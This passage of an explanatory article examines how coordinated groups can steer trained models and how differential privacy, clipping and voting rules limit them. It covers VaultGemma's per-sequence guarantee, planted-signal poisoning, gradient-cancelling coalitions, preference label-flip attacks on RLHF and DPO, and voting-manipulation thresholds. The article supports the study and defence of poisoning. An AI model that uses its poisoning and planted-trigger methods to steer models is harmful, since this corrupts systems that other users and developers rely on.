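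A looser guarantee reduces the error, but not by enough to make the approach attractive. Suppose the developer settles for ε = 1 for the 500 people as a group, which lets the group multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 2.7. The noise then has a scale of 0.1, so the developer accepts a random error on every occasion that is typically as large as the most the coalition could have moved the average. Adding reporters helps against a group of fixed size, since with a million reporters the scale for 500 people falls to 0.001, but against a group that makes up 5% of all reporters it stays at 0.1 however many people join.

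Because the noise is centred on zero, it also doesn't offset the coalition's push. If 500 people move the average by 0.1 without noise, they still move its expected value by 0.1 with noise. Adding more noise reduces their control over the outcome only by reducing everyone's, including that of the 9,500 honest reporters.

The developer must also decide how large a group to plan for before seeing one. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) describes this problem in "unlearning", the removal of people's data from a model after training. A developer who relies on noise added during training must add enough for the largest group that might ask to leave, even if most requests come from individuals. The paper's own method can start from a model trained with little or no noise. It sets the noise for each request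 when the request arrives, according to its size.

They treat users who leave independently as separate requests, each with its own guarantee, but require the developer to merge coordinated users into one group. The same rule makes sense for influence, but it depends on knowing who is coordinating, and a group that wants to change a model has less reason to reveal this than a group that wants its data removed.

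### What counts as one person

The definition refers to "one person's record", but mathematically the record can be any unit the developer chooses, such as a rating, a document, an account or a person. Two systems with the same ε can offer very different protection if they use different units.

Suppose a developer protects each thumbs-up or thumbs-down click with ε = 0.1. A user who clicks once can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.1. A user who clicks 100 times counts as a group of 100, so the limit for her alone is about 22,000. Twenty people with 50 clicks each count as a group of 1,000, and their limit has more than 40 digits.

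Developers can avoid this by making the user the unit of privacy. They clip each user's whole update, as Xie and colleagues describe, and scale the noise to the clipping limit. In practice, k is then the number of accounts, so one person with a hundred accounts still has a group's influence.

The same reasoning applies within each step of private training. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) shows that, with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise, detecting one changed example in a batch is no easier than telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation σ, centred on 0 and 1. If k examples change and all push the same way, the second centre moves to k.

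Random batches strengthen the privacy guarantee because each example is used in only some of the training steps. But a group that supplies many examples takes part in more of the steps than a single example does.

### Ten sequences in VaultGemma, and a hundred

VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives its guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The guarantee applies to sequences rather than to people or documents. A long document spans several sequences, and one sequence can hold several short documents.

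With ε at 2, changing one sequence can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e², or about 7.4, times its original value, plus a small added term. For ten sequences, ε becomes 20, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the added term is 0.008. An outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance could then rise to nearly one in two without breaking the guarantee. At thirteen sequences, the added term exceeds 1, so the formula no longer limits the probability of any outcome.

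One author can easily reach ten sequences, since a 10,000-token article fills nearly that many. The training program sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence as a separate unit. It also compares training with a sequence to training with that sequence blanked out. Replacing an honest sequence with a false one therefore takes two steps, from honest to blank and from blank to false, so five replacements weaken the guarantee as much as ten additions.

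The real influence of ten sequences is probably much smaller than these figures allow, because a single published pair of ε and δ mostly reflects very rare outcomes. A standard approximation for Gaussian noise with random batches gives a rough idea of what happens to more ordinary ones:

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Here q is the chance that a given sequence is in a batch, T is the number of steps, and σ is the noise relative to the clipping limit. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with σ of 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per batch. If its 13 trillion training tokens make up about 12.7 billion sequences, μ is roughly 0.05. Ten sequences could then raise the probability of an outcome from 5% to about 12%, and a hundred could make it nearly certain. These figures are approximations, not guarantees, and assume that every sequence's gradient is as large as clipping allows and points in the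 same direction.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement, that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They add that protection for each user would be better where the developer can tell which data belong to whom. Training is meant to learn what many sources repeat, and the privacy noise has the same effect on a fact that many people wrote down independently as on a claim that one campaign published many times.

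Memorization tests of VaultGemma are consistent with a guarantee that covers one sequence and weakens with each repetition. Google tried about a million samples of the training data and found none that the model could complete word for word. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, instead tested about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first half of a passage, VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained without privacy noise. The researchers could not see VaultGemma's training data, so they don't know how many copies of each passage it contains. The test also measured copying, not influence on opinions or behaviour.

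Even protecting a single sequence substantially reduces a model's performance. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size, trained without privacy noise, answered 39.8%. Overall, VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. Extending the same guarantee to groups of ten or a hundred sequences would require more noise, or much larger batches to offset it.

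## Proofs and experiments on organized users steering trained models

Group privacy limits how far k people could move a model if they all pushed as hard as possible in the same direction. It doesn't explain how they would do it, or how many people a group needs to get what it wants. Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic took up those questions in 2023 in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their model, a firm trains on data from a population, and a coalition controls a share α of that data. The members agree on a rule for changing their data, and the firm then trains on the mixture

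P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is everyone's ordinary data and P* is what the coalition supplies. The coalition decides what level of success would satisfy it, and the critical mass is the smallest α that reaches that level.

Such a coalition need not be hostile. Solanki and colleagues give the example of job applicants who want the program that sorts their résumés by skill to place them more favourably.

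### Planting a signal

The applicants could all add the same unusual formatting tag to their résumés and claim the same sought-after skill. If the program learns to connect the tag with the skill, it will then classify any résumé with the tag as showing that skill, whatever else it contains. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal.

A small coalition can succeed when few other résumés contain its tag. Suppose the firm has 10,000 résumés, of which 100 come from the coalition, and 10 of the other 9,900 contain the tag by chance. Of the 110 résumés with the tag, 100 have the coalition's label. In the simplest version of the theory, the firm learns the best possible classifier for its data, which gives each kind of résumé its most common label. The coalition then succeeds with 1% of the data, and 11 members would have been enough. If a tenth of ordinary résumés had the tag, the coalition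 would need about 910 members.

The critical mass therefore depends heavily on how rare the signal is. Real training is less exact, and a network may well ignore a pattern that appears in 11 examples out of 10,000. Still, honest data does little to counteract a rare signal, so capped training protects a model least against such signals. Some poisoning attacks depend on the number of planted samples rather than their share, so collecting more honest data does not weaken them.

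### Moving the whole model

A coalition that wants to change how a model treats ordinary inputs has a harder task, because everyone else's data pull the other way. Hardt and colleagues describe a strategy for this too. At each training step, the members supply data whose average gradient is

−((1 − α)/α) × g₀ + ξ(θ − θ*),

where g₀ is the average gradient of the ordinary data, θ is the current model, θ* is the model the coalition wants, and ξ is a positive number that sets the strength of the pull. The first part cancels what the model would have learned from everybody else. The second part moves the model towards θ*, since training steps go against the gradient. If the coalition can do this all the way from the starting model to θ*, the remaining distance shrinks at every step, and it shrinks faster the larger the coalition's share.

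To cancel the ordinary gradients, each member of a coalition with share α must supply a gradient (1 − α)/α times as long as their average, which is 19 times for a 5% coalition and 99 times for a 1% coalition. Clipping limits each member's gradient to length C, so the coalition can cancel the ordinary gradients only where their average is below αC/(1 − α), or about 5% of C for a 5% coalition and 1% for a 1% coalition. A small coalition can still reach its target under a clip, but only by a route along which the average ordinary gradient stays that small.

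### How many changed records a privacy guarantee covers

A certificate is a proof that no attack of up to a given size can change some outcome, however clever the attack. Differential privacy supplies such proofs almost for free, because group privacy applies to any outcome. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what it implies for attacks on training data. They measure an attack by its cost J, which is how far the trained model is, on average over the noise, from what the attackers want. If attackers change k records and training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, then

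J(after) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(before).

To cut the cost by a factor τ, the attackers must therefore change at least (1/ε) × ln τ records. With ε = 0.1, that is 7 records to halve the cost, 24 to cut it tenfold and 47 to cut it a hundredfold. With ε = 1, the minimums are 1, 3 and 5 records. When δ is above zero, the guarantee gives no protection once the attackers change enough records, which happens at 109 if the cost starts at half its maximum, ε is 0.1 and δ is 10^−6.

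These are minimum numbers, and real attacks may need far more. Ma and colleagues tested this with attackers who knew the whole dataset and the training method, but not the random draw of the noise. On a set of 317 points with ε = 0.1, changing 10 points left the attacker's loss (lower is better for the attacker) at 3.43 in one attack, and changing all 317 reduced it only to 1.20. Under the formula, changing 100 points could have cut the loss by a factor of up to 22,000. They suggest that either the formula is loose because it ignores how the model learns, or better attacks exist. The attacks became more effective as the number of changed points grew from 20 to 100. In another test, on 1,598 wines with ε = 1, changing about 6% of the records made the model rate a poor wine much higher.

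Xie and colleagues proved a more concrete certificate for federated learning, where the unit can be a whole user. Suppose the model, averaged over the randomness of training, gives its preferred answer a confidence of F_A and the runner-up F_B. The preferred answer stays the same for any number of hostile users below

K = (1/2ε) × ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

The table shows the largest number of hostile users this covers when δ is 10^−5.

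| ε per user | Confidence 60% to 40% | Confidence 90% to 10% | Confidence 99% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 109 | 225 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Like the group formula behind it, this one ignores the total number of users, so at ε = 0.1 even the strongest guarantee in the table no longer holds once there are 23 hostile users, whether there are 10,000 users in total or a million. Adding noise moves a model up the table but also to the left, because it makes the model less accurate and less confident. Xie and colleagues found that moderately strong privacy certified models against the largest number of hostile users, and that very strong privacy certified them against fewer. The guarantee also applies to the average over many possible training runs, while a firm usually trains and releases one model.

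Later work has refined and extended this kind of proof. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses differential privacy to certify systems that learn from recorded decisions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) corrects an earlier analysis that had overlooked that k changed records can have k times the influence of one. Its own method of tracking privacy certifies higher accuracy than the earlier method on two standard image datasets.

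Experiments give a more favourable picture than any of these proofs. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing how defences interact, reports an attack on a language model with three billion parameters. With 67 poisoned records and no defence, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time. Private training with ε = 1 cut this to 2.0% and lowered accuracy by less than eight points. Even ε = 8 cut the success rate to 3.6%. For 67 records at ε = 1, the group formula allows probabilities to grow by a factor of about 10^29, so no certificate of this type explains the result. With 3,367 poisoned records, about fifty times as many, the defence had no effect. *Amulet* also cites one case in which private models were more vulnerable than ordinary ones, and another in which the benefit came entirely from clipping, with privacy settings too loose to certify anything.

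### Flipped preferences

Ratings affect a chatbot's behaviour more directly than ordinary training records do, and in tests feedback from a single user has been enough to shift a language model. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) gives a theory of attacks through such feedback on RLHF and on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers without first building a reward model.

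Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, prove guarantees for DPO that don't rely on privacy noise, for attackers who reverse the preferred answer in at most K of N pairs. Their proofs cover models much simpler than a language model, in which the odds of each answer depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing a pair in these models shifts its gradient by a fixed amount that depends only on how different the two answers are, so the developer can calculate in advance how much damage each reversal could do. Their method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs that could do the most damage if reversed, without trying to guess which ones the attackers have reversed.

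Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and K is 500. Each of the 500 most influential pairs could shift the sum of gradients by up to 1, and each of the others by up to 0.1. Without a defence, attackers who choose the most influential pairs can shift the average gradient by up to 0.05. After trimming, the remaining reversals can shift it by at most about 0.005. But trimming also deletes honest information, which can shift the average by up to 0.055 even if nobody attacks.

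In this worst case, the trimmed method's total guarantee is weaker than the simple one for ordinary DPO, whatever numbers are used. Trimming helps when the deleted pairs mostly repeat what the others already show. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank methods, and in their experiments hard trimming was most useful when the reversals were concentrated on influential pairs.

Unlike the privacy certificates, this guarantee depends on the share K/N, so it covers any number of reversed pairs if the dataset is large enough. Dividing it by μ, which measures how strongly the honest data constrain the model, limits how far the model can shift, so the limit is weak where those data provide little constraint. K counts pairs rather than people, and the developer has to guess it in advance.

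### Critical mass under private training

Solanki and colleagues tested coalitions against DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. At each step, DP-SGD clips every example's gradient to length at most C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to their sum. A larger σ gives a smaller ε.

The theorem they prove for this method adds a noise term to the earlier result on redirecting gradients. With high probability, the model's distance from the coalition's target after T steps is at most

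(1 − ηB)^T × (starting distance) + (σC/b) × Γ × Δ,

where η is the step size, b is the smallest batch size, and B is proportional to the coalition's share. Γ measures how the noise builds up over the steps, and Δ grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A larger coalition benefits twice, since a larger B shrinks the first term faster and also reduces Γ. The clip works in both directions, because a larger C lets the coalition pull harder but also increases the noise.

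This theorem limits the remaining distance, so it gives a lower bound on the coalition's success. More noise lowers that bound but doesn't necessarily make the coalition do worse, because its actual success may be far above the bound. The bound is probably very low in practice, since the image classifier in the experiments has roughly 11 million parameters and the square root of that is about 3,300. Proving that privacy stops coalitions would require an upper bound on success, and the one from group privacy is too weak to be useful at this scale. One percent of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, is 500 images, and with ε = 1 the group privacy formula allows a factor of e^500.

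The evidence that privacy hinders coalitions therefore comes from the experiments. The researchers used CIFAR-10, MNIST's handwritten digits, a set of real résumés and a bank's marketing records. For each dataset, coalitions of different sizes added a signal to their examples, such as a faint grid over an image or a rare character every 20 words in a résumé, and gave all those examples the same label. Success was the share of test cases that the model assigned to that label once the signal was added. The critical mass was the smallest coalition with near-perfect success. The researchers trained each combination three times, at six values of ε from 1 to 15 and without privacy.

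On all four datasets, the critical mass rose as ε fell. This held for tighter and looser clips and for a method that sets the clip automatically. A firm that trains privately makes it harder for an organized group to steer its model, even if the group has a legitimate grievance.

Solanki and colleagues conclude that firms "cannot rely on privacy mechanisms" to prevent significant influence without making their models uncompetitive. Their accuracy figures, shown here with gradients clipped at the median length, support this better on some datasets than on others.

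| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 15 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 80% |

On the photographs, strong privacy roughly halves the model's accuracy. A tighter clip reduces the loss, but accuracy at ε = 1 is 57%, still far below 86%. On the résumés, accuracy drops ten points as soon as the firm trains privately, but falls no further as ε tightens from 15 to 1. With the strongest setting, a firm would lose five points on the digits and two on the bank records. Whether a firm can resist coalitions this way without losing much accuracy seems to depend on how hard its task is, and VaultGemma's results suggest that large language models are closer to the photographs than to the digits.

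The guarantee is also incomplete in two of the four tests, those on photographs and résumés. The researchers started from a model already trained without privacy and, as is common, applied DP-SGD only in the final stage, so ε covers only the data from that stage. Neither the clip nor the noise would apply to text or images that a coalition had contributed to the first stage.

Coalitions may not always want weaker privacy. In a simple cost model, Solanki and colleagues assume that as privacy weakens (ε rises), organizing enough people gets easier but the risk that somebody identifies the members grows. An intermediate level of privacy therefore suits the coalition best. The numbers in the model are arbitrary, but the argument is plausible for workers who fear retaliation. Solanki and colleagues also note that firms could use privacy as a pretext for weakening organized users' influence, though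 they found no specific evidence that any firm has done so.

### Forty users and a "Not Interested" button

Users can also steer a recommender system with ordinary buttons, without editing any training data. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) studies a system designed to limit unwanted videos. The system predicts how likely each user is to press "Not Interested" on each video and removes videos whose predicted risk is above a threshold. It uses the same threshold for everybody, set strictly enough to keep the average rate of unwanted videos in a sample of users below a target.

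A coalition can exploit the average. If its members press the button on harmless videos, the measured rate stays high however many risky videos the system removes, so the threshold becomes stricter for everyone. De Toni and colleagues prove that the expected rate for other users is then at most

t − (K/(Q + 1)) × r, or zero if that is negative,

where t is the target, Q is the number of users in the sample, K of them belong to the coalition, and r is the coalition's own measured rate. Each member uses up part of the allowance, so the effect is linear in K, just as with a plain average.

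But honest users rarely press the button. On Kuaishou, the Chinese video platform that supplied the data, the average user presses it for about 0.002% of videos. If 1% of users form a coalition and press it for 0.1% of videos, they add 0.001 percentage points to the average, half as much as everyone else combined. If they press it for 10% of videos, they add fifty times as much as everyone else. A coalition of 1% can therefore dominate the measurement without breaking the platform's rules.

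In simulations with this data, a coalition of about 40 users, 1% of the sample, cut the ranking quality for other users by up to 20%. The measure, nDCG, gives more credit for relevant videos near the top of the list. With about eight users, the loss reached roughly 10%. Quality fell because the system replaces removed videos with ones that the user has already seen and not objected to. In the worst case, up to 80% of the recommendations were repeats. Other users still saw fewer unwanted videos than the platform's formal promise allowed.

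These worst cases assume that the coalition knows the system's internal risk scores, which outsiders would have to guess, and marks the lowest-scoring videos. When eight or so users marked the most-liked videos instead, ranking quality fell by about 2% rather than 10%. Most such strategies had little effect unless members marked around a tenth of everything they saw, which would make them easier to detect.

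The coalition also failed to suppress content of its choice. Marking only videos from one category reduced that category's exposure no more than marking the same number of videos at random, because the threshold depends on how many videos users mark, not which ones. This result may be specific to the experiment, which kept the ranking model fixed and adjusted only the threshold. A platform that retrained its ranking model on the button presses might well learn to avoid the category.

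The researchers then gave each user a separate threshold, based on that user's own presses. Under the strongest attack, nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by up to 0.3 compared with the shared threshold, and repeats fell by about 99%. Some of that gain is unrelated to the coalition, because most people mark very little and a personal threshold removes few of their videos. The main lesson is still that a coalition can't spoil a setting that each person makes only for herself. Personal thresholds work for a video feed, but they don't help with behaviour that a developer has to set once for all users of a model.

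### Playlists and rival groups

In a 2024 study of music recommendation, Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner found an even smaller critical mass. As De Toni and colleagues describe the study, fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data significantly raised the visibility of an underrepresented artist by changing the order of songs in their playlists. Unlike the video study, this one retrained the recommender. Few playlists include such an artist, so, as with the rare tag on a résumé, there is little honest data to counteract the fans' changes.

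Most of these experiments have a single coalition facing people who don't organize. Two 2025 studies by Aditya Karan and colleagues, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* and *Sync or Sink*, instead have several groups with different goals acting on the same system. According to De Toni and colleagues, this work finds that a group's size matters more to its success than how similar its members are.

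When groups have conflicting goals, the outcome depends on how the system combines data. In a plain average, opposing pushes offset each other, so 500 people pushing up and 300 pushing down have the same effect as 200 pushing up. With planted signals, the smaller group may have no effect. Suppose 300 applicants pair a tag with one label and 200 pair it with another. In the simplest version of the theory, the model gives every résumé with the tag the first group's label. Anyone who discovers the tag can therefore cancel the work of 300 people by adding slightly more than 300 correctly labelled examples that contain it.

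Groups with the same goal can also fail if they use different tags. If the critical mass is 400 people, a group of 300 and a group of 200 will succeed if they share a tag, but both will fail if each uses its own.

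## How many coordinated voters it takes to change a decision

Many choices that shape a shared model are all-or-nothing, like the contest between two groups that plant the same tag. A developer adopts a proposed rule or drops it, and a pair of answers goes into training with one marked as better. A coalition can move an average slightly, but it either flips a yes-or-no decision or leaves it unchanged, so its influence on these decisions depends on how often a coalition of its size can flip one.

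### The square root of the electorate

Suppose 10,000 people vote on whether the assistant should push back against users, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. The margin (yes votes minus no votes) averages zero. Each vote adds 1 or −1 to it, so its standard deviation is √10,000 = 100.

Now 100 more people join and all vote yes. They lose only if the others' margin is below −100, which is more than one standard deviation below its average and happens about 16% of the time. Yes therefore wins about 84% of the time, up from half the time without them, so they change about 34 of every 100 decisions. One extra voter changes about 0.4 of every 100.

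A coalition of c√n people wins such a vote with probability Φ(c), the chance that a standard normal draw falls below c. With a million voters, a coalition needs 1,000 people for the same 84% chance of winning, so the required share shrinks as the electorate grows, as it did for averages. A group that keeps a 1% share as the electorate grows goes from winning most balanced votes to winning almost all of them.

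The sum changes if the others lean 52 to 48 towards no. Their margin is then about −400, give or take 100. A coalition needs 400 people for an even chance and 500 for 84%, while 100 people win only about 0.1% of the time. With a million voters the same lean produces a margin of −40,000, so an even chance takes 40,000 people, again 4% of the electorate. The threshold is of order √n when opinion is balanced and of order n when it is not. (Converts count double. If the coalition persuades people who would have voted no, each switch moves the margin by two, so 200 converts do the work of 400 newcomers.)

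### Beyond two options

With three or more options, the square-root threshold holds under nearly all of the many ways to count votes. Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, defined a class of rules in which each ballot produces a list of scores and the result depends only on the order of the totals. The class includes plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, and almost every other rule that people commonly use or study.

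A coalition's power provably depends on whether it grows more slowly or faster than √n, where n is the number of voters. A coalition that grows as n^(1/4) has 10 people among 10,000 voters and about 32 among a million. The upper limit on its chance of success falls to about a third of its previous value each time the electorate grows a hundredfold. A coalition that grows as n^(3/4) has 1,000 people among 10,000 voters and about 32,000 among a million. It can almost always elect whichever option it likes, and its chance of failing shrinks exponentially with √n.

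That left open what happens when the coalition's size is close to √n. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) settled this for coalitions of size c√n. The result assumes a fixed number of options and a rule that treats all voters alike. Votes are independent draws from one distribution that gives every possible ranking a minimum positive probability. Every option must also keep a minimum chance of winning however large the electorate becomes. This rules out the 52-to-48 case, where the trailing option's chance of winning approaches zero as the electorate grows.

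Under these assumptions, the probability that the coalition can elect any option approaches 1 as c grows. For generalized scoring rules, they also show that this probability is close to zero when c is small and rises smoothly as c grows, so there is no critical size at which a coalition suddenly takes control.

The theorem describes how the threshold grows, but its constant is too large to use for planning. For two equally popular options and a 95% chance of being able to elect either, the formula in the proof gives c ≈ 115, or 11,500 coordinated voters in an electorate of 10,000. A direct calculation for the same case gives 196 voters.

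Mossel and colleagues also distinguish a coalition fixed in advance from one chosen after seeing the votes. Suppose 10,000 people vote at random between two options. Fifty people chosen beforehand can decide the result 38% of the time. A campaign that knows how everyone voted and can pay any 50 people to switch can change the result 68% of the time, because it pays only voters on the winning side. Secret ballots therefore provide some of the protection that people usually credit to the cap.

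*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) shows that under many common rules, the likelihood that some coalition of up to B of the n voters can change the winner to one they all prefer is of order B/√n, until B reaches about √n. Each new member therefore adds roughly the same amount. Making the last-placed option win is harder. With three options, under most rules that award fixed points for each rank, the likelihood is of order (B/√n)², so a coalition half the size has about a quarter of the chance.

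The voting rule still has some effect on how large a coalition must be. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, compared rules that award points by rank to find which one requires the largest coalition on average in a large electorate. For three or four options, it is the Borda rule, which gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. For five or more, it is a rule under which each voter approves half the options. But the result of Mossel and colleagues holds for any rule that treats voters alike, so a better rule can raise c, but the coalition size still grows with the square root of the number of voters.

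### Simulated elections

*An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) tests coalitions in elections far smaller than those the theorems describe. Under single transferable voting, voters rank the candidates, and the count repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. Each simulated election had n candidates and n honest voters with random ballots. When a coalition of about √n members all cast the same ballot, a randomly chosen candidate won about half the time. With 64 honest voters, that coalition has eight members. Without it, the candidate would win at most a few percent of the time.

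A coalition's chance of changing the decision still rose smoothly with its size, and the curve did not steepen as elections grew. Walsh had every member vote identically. A coalition can sometimes do better by splitting its votes, so his figures may understate its power.

An earlier set of experiments, in Walsh (2009), *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, used three candidates and a veto rule, under which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Votes carried random weights. The coalition's success closely followed the curve

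1 − (2/3) × e^(−m/√n),

where m is the coalition's size and n the number of other voters. With no coalition, its candidate wins a third of the time, as one would expect. At √n members the figure is 75%, and at 2√n it is 91%.

Both papers bear on whether computational difficulty protects elections from manipulation, as people have long hoped. In almost all of the millions of elections Walsh simulated, a computer quickly found a successful manipulation or proved that none existed. This was despite the fact that working out which false ballots to cast can be extremely hard in principle, with single transferable voting the best-known rule for which this is true. The theorems also assume that the coalition knows how everyone else votes. Real groups rarely know this, and with three or more options their lack of information probably protects a decision more than computational difficulty does.

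### When people don't vote independently

All of these √n results assume that votes are independent, but evidence from real elections goes against this. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If voters were independent, a state with 100 times as many voters would have percentage margins a tenth as large. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting curve for the state results makes them about half as large. Margins also shrank only slightly with the size of the electorate in elections to US legislatures and in European national elections.

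Gelman and colleagues attribute this to shared swings. A recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, and adding voters does not average that movement away. When they removed each year's national swing from the presidential results and randomly grouped congressional districts into artificial states, the square-root pattern reappeared almost exactly.

The threshold rises when voters' opinions swing together. Suppose the public's lean on each question varies around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, which Gelman and colleagues mention as a simple alternative to coin-flipping. The margin then has a standard deviation of about a tenth of the electorate, whatever the electorate's size. The threshold rises less if voters move together only in small blocs. If each community of 100 votes as one, there are a hundredth as many independent decisions, each worth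 100 votes, so the threshold is ten times higher than with independent voters but still grows as √n. The table gives the coalition size that wins 84% of the time in each case.

| How the other voters behave | 10,000 other voters | 1,000,000 other voters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and evenly split | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Evenly split communities of 100 that vote as one | 1,000 (10%) | 10,000 (1%) |
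| Independent, leaning 52 to 48 the other way | 500 (5%) | 41,000 (4.1%) |
| A shared lean that typically strays 5 points from even | 1,000 (10%) | 100,000 (10%) |

The last row is probably closest to how a large public votes, and its results are better for a developer than the theorems suggest. With 10,000 other voters, a coalition of 100 wins 54% of the time instead of 84%, and changes the result on about 4% of questions instead of 34%. A 1% coalition does equally well among a million voters.

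Walsh also tried correlated ballots and ballots from two real votes, one by ten teams of scientists choosing a spacecraft's trajectory and the other by a university hiring committee. A single manipulator's prospects were similar to those in random elections. We can learn little from this about votes that swing together, because Walsh built the larger elections by drawing ballots at random from the few real ones, which makes the votes independent again, and he did not test coalitions on them.

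Correlated votes can also help a coalition. Xia's model lets an adversary alter a fixed share of the votes, however small, before the coalition acts. In the worst case, the adversary can create a near-tie at will, so the chance that a single voter can change the result no longer falls as the electorate grows. Ordinary swings mostly push results away from a tie, but two opposed camps of similar size, each voting as a bloc, would keep results close for years. Blocs are also easier to recruit than individual voters. In the table's second row, a campaign needs 1,000 votes, but if ten community leaders can each deliver 100, it needs to persuade only ten people.

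### What one vote each does and doesn't cap

When each person gets one vote, everyone has the same small influence, even if 100 of them coordinate. Together they change about 100 times as many results as one of them would alone, much as they would move an average about 100 times as far. But each result they change is a whole decision that applies to everyone. Suppose a developer settles 100 either-or questions about the assistant by majority vote among 10,000 people. With the shared lean described above, a coalition of 100 can expect to decide about four of those questions. If voters are independent and evenly split, it can expect to decide about 34.

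In a small electorate, very few coordinated people can change a decision. In a simple majority vote among 1,000 people, roughly the number who took part in Anthropic's 2023 exercise on rules for a chatbot, about 32 people voting alike would win 84% of evenly split questions. Where users choose which answers to rate, a group of five can decide the result for a pair of answers with 25 ratings.

A campaign with a running tally or a good poll can also skip lopsided questions and send its members to the close ones, where it will nearly always win. The 4% above is an average over all questions, so it understates what a well-informed campaign achieves for its effort.

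Tightening the cap on votes does not change any result, because giving everyone half a vote halves both the coalition's total and the margin it must overcome. Clipping an average more tightly does reduce what each coalition member can add.

Requiring a clear lead helps on some questions. If the developer changes a rule only when yes leads by at least 400 votes, a coalition of 100 will almost never force a change on a question where 10,000 independent voters are evenly split. But it can still force a change when the other voters favour yes by 300 to 400 votes. A coalition of 100 that prefers the existing rule can also block a change when the others favour yes by 400 to 500. The required lead changes the margin at which a small group can decide the outcome, and it favours the existing rule.

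## When no coalition can gain by misreporting

A coalition large enough to change a decision still has no reason to lie if its members can't get a result they like better by misreporting together. Rules with this property are rarer than rules that protect only against a single liar.

### Two definitions for groups

Strategyproofness means that no single reporter can gain by lying alone. Group strategyproofness extends this to coalitions and has two forms. The weak form rules out joint misreports that benefit every member of the coalition. The strong form also rules out those that benefit some members and harm none.

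A vote between two options can satisfy the weak form but fail the strong form. Suppose Ann prefers A, Cara prefers B and Ben has no preference. The developer picks A if more people report preferring A than B, and otherwise picks B. With honest reports the count is 1 to 1, so B wins. If Ben reports that he prefers A, then A wins by 2 to 1. Ann gains and Ben loses nothing, so the rule fails the strong form. It satisfies the weak form because everyone who would gain from a switch to A already reports preferring A, so they can't help A further by misreporting, and the same is true of B.

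*The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (Basile, Bhaskara Rao and Rao, 2024) uses the weak form for votes of this kind. So does *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (Mandal, 2023), on the ground that if every member gains, each clearly has a reason to take part. The strong form is probably the better test for a campaign, since people who don't care about a question are the easiest to recruit. The two forms are equivalent if nobody is ever indifferent between two results, because any change then makes each member either better or worse off.

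### Three options leave only a dictator

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved the central result on lying in votes. Suppose a rule picks one of at least three options, each of which can win, and people may rank the options in any order. Then the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's first choice always wins.

The difficulty can arise with just three voters. Ann ranks the options A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Suppose an option wins whenever two of the three voters rank it first. Here each voter has a different first choice, so the rule has to pick a winner in some other way.

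- If it picks A, Ben gets his last choice. He can put C first, which makes C win along with Cara's vote, and he prefers C to A.
- If it picks B, Cara can put A first and get A.
- If it picks C, Ann can put B first and get B.

So whatever the rule does with these rankings, one person gains by lying. Giving up majority rule doesn't help. One standard proof starts from the fact that, under a strategyproof rule, all the voters together can secure any option by ranking it first. It then splits any group with that power in two and uses the same cycle of rankings to show that one of the parts has the power by itself. Repeating the split leaves one person who can secure any option by ranking it first.

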